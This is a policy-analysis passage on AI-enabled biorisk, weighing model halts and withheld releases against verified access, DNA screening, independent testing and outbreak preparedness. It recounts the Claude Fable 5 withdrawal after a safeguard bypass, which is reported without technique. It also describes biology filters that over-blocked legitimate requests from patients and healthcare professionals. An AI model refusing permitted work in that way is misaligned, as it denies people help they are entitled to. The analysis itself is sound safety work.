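| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | No warning if authorities recognise half of failures | No warning if they recognise a tenth of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

When attacks rarely succeed, many fail before one works, and somebody will probably notice one of the failures. If AI makes success much more likely, there are fewer failures to notice. Gradual improvement in AI would leave more time for clumsy attempts while success was still unlikely, but a sudden jump could skip that stage. The formula also overstates the chance of a useful warning, because it counts one that comes the day before the attack.

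People must also understand what they have noticed. In the five cases, investigators had the users' own messages, yet experts still could not agree on whether the messages showed weapons work. Near misses from novices are more likely to be obvious, because novices make crude mistakes and may say what they want. A state programme can hide its failures, and its early research may look like ordinary science. It is therefore most reasonable to expect near misses to come first when amateurs work with known weapons, and least reasonable when a skilled team develops novel ones.

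AI companies may notice some attempts that governments would miss. Anthropic argues that this early information could lead to new policy or, in the most extreme cases, to arrests. But a company can monitor only what passes through its own servers, so it can't see what somebody does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Kaelber adds that the key AI tools for designing biological products are not chatbots. Researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens say that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments.

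Even where a company can watch for misuse, a warning depends on its willingness to do so and to report what it finds. As Gounder points out, no US law required Anthropic to build the filter that blocked the request in May or to publish the five cases.

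## What a stop would cost, and whether other measures would do as well

Even if the danger is real and the evidence for it arrives in time, a stop is the wrong response if it barely reduces the risk, or if a less disruptive measure would reduce it as much.

### What AI adds to biology research

Researchers have already measured some of AI's benefits to medicine. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a common, harmless laboratory procedure. Scientists tested the changes and gave the model the results, which it used to suggest more. The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original.

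OpenAI measured a 79-fold increase in how much usable product the procedure yielded from the same starting material, and the gain was specific to OpenAI's set-up. This doesn't make research 79 times as fast. If a procedure takes up 5% of a project's time, making it instant would shorten the project by only 5%.

The second example is closer to medicine. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Because this ability could also help someone develop a weapon, Anthropic does not offer it to general users of its most capable model.

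We can't tell from either result how much sooner a treatment will reach patients, and we would need to know that to estimate the losses from a stop. Suppose a future treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. If a stop delayed it by six months, 50,000 people would die whom the treatment would have saved. If clinical trials and manufacturing caused most of the wait, the same stop might delay the treatment by only a month, and the number would be about 8,000. Losses like these belong in the monthly cost, C, of the earlier break-even example.

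### Halting training or withholding release

During a training halt, scientists could keep using existing models, including GPT-5 and its successors, but every field would have to wait for the next one. If Gates is right that models became dangerous early in 2026, a halt now would leave that danger in place. A halt makes more sense for someone who thinks today's models are tolerable and fears that the next generation will pass CB-2.

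Withholding a model from general release sacrifices fewer benefits than a stop, because the developer can still give it to the people who would benefit most. Anthropic did this for cyber defenders with Claude Mythos 5, and a company could do the same for vaccine researchers. Small laboratories and anyone else the developer had not thought to invite would go without access.

Keeping only the model's weights private is even less of a burden. Most users would notice no difference, though some researchers need to modify a model, or to run it on their own computers to keep their data confidential.

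### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The only large withdrawal of a frontier model so far was over cyber misuse. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials. On Friday morning the officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed.

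Accounts of what followed differ. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* repeats a report that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and that the letter imposing export controls arrived only at about 5:30 p.m. The controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

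Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fable 5 had been off for about 18 days, roughly five times as long as it had been on.

A new filter and promises from Anthropic ended the dispute. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to report significant new ways to bypass its safeguards. The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, so the episode continued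 to inconvenience users after the model came back.

The withdrawal probably did not make anyone much safer. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the government's response did not match what the report contained. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the affair by pausing access itself.

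Anthropic also objected that the standard, if the government applied it to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

SecureBio thinks that improvising like this would be much more dangerous in biology. Testers can often see whether a model can attack software, because the whole attack happens on a computer. Biological harm also takes physical work, so a dangerous ability will probably emerge gradually, and officials may not agree on when it has arrived. SecureBio therefore wants independent testing, standard tests and access controls in place beforehand. It builds such tests, so it would benefit if its advice were followed, but the Fable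 episode supports that advice. The government took nine hours to get a model switched off and 18 days to settle whether that had been necessary, even though evidence about software attacks is comparatively easy to check. The Commerce Department can still reimpose its controls. SecureBio leaves open who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and what should happen then.

### Restricting only the biology

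Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid the greater disruption of holding back the whole model until better filters were ready. Waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some people's sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

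In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its filter learns from, and in the company's tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If Anthropic is right that the requests it no longer diverts are safe to answer, most of the original diversions protected nobody. They affected people who wanted to understand their symptoms or a laboratory result, as well as healthcare professionals.

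This resulted largely from a crude filter, and about two months after the launch Anthropic had removed most of it. The remaining 15% may matter more to medicine. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for their work. Better filters can't fully solve this, because some legitimate research closely resembles misuse. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

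### Would rivals fill the gap?

The usual objection to a stop by one developer is that the others will carry on. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, said that the action against Fable 5 made little sense for a government that wants to stay ahead of China. He also expected the action to send Chinese-born researchers home (Kahn). The objection combines two claims, that attackers will use another model and that the developer or country that stops will lose its lead.

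An attacker needs only one capable model and can choose the least protected, so a stop by one company does almost nothing if someone else already offers the same help. By Anthropic's account, the withdrawal of Fable 5 was such a case. But the company wrote in August that, in biology, Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that was true, restricting those capabilities did reduce the risk, even though no rival had stopped.

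The benefit of a stop lasts only until an equally capable model appears without good safeguards. If a developer stops for a year and the nearest such model is six months behind, the stop prevents some misuse in the first six months and almost none in the second, though the second half is just as burdensome. Nobody knows how far behind the nearest such model really is. The gap seems short on written virology questions, since OpenAI's newest model does about as well as Anthropic's. But OpenAI's model has safeguards of its own, so an attacker gains less from it than from an unprotected model with the same score.

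Even a short stop gives people time, but its value depends on how they use it. The new US rules on screening DNA orders, for example, take effect over 340 days. By stopping, a developer with a lead of about a year could let the rules come fully into force before an equally capable model reached the public. A three-month lead would be too short for that, though the developer could still finish its own filters.

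A developer could also promise to stop for as long as named rivals do the same. This removes most of the competitive loss, but each company has to be able to check on the others. An agreement to withhold release is much more practical than one to halt training, because anyone can see whether a rival has released a model, while training happens out of sight. Either agreement could collapse if one capable developer refused to join.

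Supporters of a stop also hope it would set a norm. Companies do copy each other's safety policies, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did with Anthropic's. But those policies didn't require anyone to give up a product straight away, and there is much less evidence that a company will give one up because a rival did.

The fear of losing the lead in AI is a serious argument against a long training halt, because general-purpose models matter to the whole economy and to national defence. It is a weak argument against restricting answers to a narrow set of biology questions. A company that refuses to answer dangerous virology questions from users it hasn't vetted may lose some customers in the drug industry, but this won't cause any country to fall behind in AI.

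None of these replies deals with a developer abroad that publishes an open-weight model and ignores both foreign law and its rivals' promises. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that companies' safeguards can't be enough, because people can run open-weight models without any oversight. A stop by an American company would have the same limitation.

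### Verified access

Under verified access, a developer offers its strongest biology abilities only to people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic has begun to do this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology. SecureBio wants a national standard to replace each company's own rules.

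Verification should stop most novices, who have no professional reason to ask for these abilities. It offers less protection against a trained scientist who has a legitimate job and harmful intentions, or one who works for a state. This weakness matters more if AI helps experts before it helps novices.

A verification scheme checks the person rather than the model, so it doesn't become obsolete when models improve, though each mistaken approval becomes more dangerous. The burden falls on students, independent researchers and scientists in countries where the developer finds it hard to vet applicants, so the scheme needs a fair and quick way to apply.

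The same idea can apply to data. A RAND report in August 2026 set out nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, some of which would protect biological datasets and design tools. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that society could produce the data needed to cure diseases while reserving the most dangerous datasets for legitimate scientists. Owens points out that restricting public data could slow research.

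### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen each order by checking what it contains and who placed it. Because screening happens at a physical stage of the work, it applies whichever AI model the customer used, and whether or not that model had safeguards. A stop by one developer would cover only that developer's models.

Screening in the United States was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen (王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The phase-in should end in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will lead suppliers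 to screen all their customers.

Only Congress can require DNA synthesis screening beyond federally funded research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the executive branch has designed a workable system for the research it funds, and that lawmakers already have a text that would cover everyone else. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Cotton's office. The Senate sent the bill to committee, and in November NTI was still calling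 on Congress to act.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives on synthesis screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. Even optimistic plans would not achieve full coverage soon. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

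Screening mainly obstructs novices and small groups, who depend on commercial suppliers much more than a state programme with its own facilities does. Screening also has to keep up with AI. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that fixed lists of known threats will not be enough once people can easily design novel organisms. It judged that this ability was considerably beyond the AI systems of the time. Screening is therefore better suited to the danger that CB-1 describes than to the novel weapons of CB-2.

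### Independent testing

Testing makes it harder for a developer to release a dangerous model by mistake or to judge its own product too kindly, but it doesn't stop an attacker. Some companies already let outsiders test for biological risk, but the companies often decide what the testers may examine, and no rule requires the companies to act on the findings. SecureBio proposes that the US government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it finds would get some protection from lawsuits.

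Virginia has gone slightly further than most. A 2026 law there directs a state commission to study whether expert bodies could check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give those that pass a public seal of approval. Participation would be voluntary, so careless developers could avoid the checks.

Tests go out of date as models improve, so someone has to keep paying for new ones. Designing them also requires information that developers lack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the government to share what it knows about biological threats with developers, and developers to give federal agencies access to their advanced models. Even a perfect test only identifies the danger, and someone must then restrict the model, so testing complements a stop more than it replaces one.

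### Preparing for an outbreak

Preparedness covers vaccines, treatments, disease surveillance and hospitals that can cope with a surge of patients. It is the only one of these measures that still helps after the others have failed, and it helps whether the outbreak began with a novice, a state, a laboratory accident or nature. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers DNA screening necessary, told *Science* that more money should go to vaccine research and hospital readiness (王). Much of that spending would be worthwhile even if AI added no biological risk.

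Preparedness may also prevent some attacks. The Belfer Center calls its version "deterrence by resilience", and RAND likewise treats preparedness as a deterrent. A government that expects its victim to contain an outbreak quickly has less to gain from causing one. This reasoning applies to attackers who weigh the gains against the risks, but not to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and would settle for fewer. Deterrence can't prevent accidents either.

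Preparedness is hard to get right. BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological agents released in cities, raised so many false alarms that people lost trust in it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Better AI could help defenders find treatments faster, but a vaccine still needs trials and factories, while an epidemic can spread in weeks. A long halt to AI training would also slow this defensive research.

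### How far these measures might lower the risk

The best published estimate comes from a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The figures are the experts' medians.

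| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a hazardous laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected closed models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the scenario about non-experts, the measures remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. If that estimate is even roughly right, they would provide most of the benefit of a training halt while sacrificing much less.

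The figures are open to doubt because they are opinions about events that have never happened, and because the respondents had to assume that major economies would adopt the measures. Most respondents also expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3 reached that level, and its median estimate for a slightly broader kind of disaster was still 0.3%, far below 1.5%. The first panel may have overestimated what AI would add, and therefore how much risk the safeguards would remove.

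The estimate also includes one kind of stop, because respondents assumed that governments would require frontier models to remain closed, ruling out open-weight releases at that level. Verified access and companies' filters also depend on these models staying closed. DNA screening and preparedness would still work if they didn't, but the survey results include no separate figure for what those two measures could achieve in that case.
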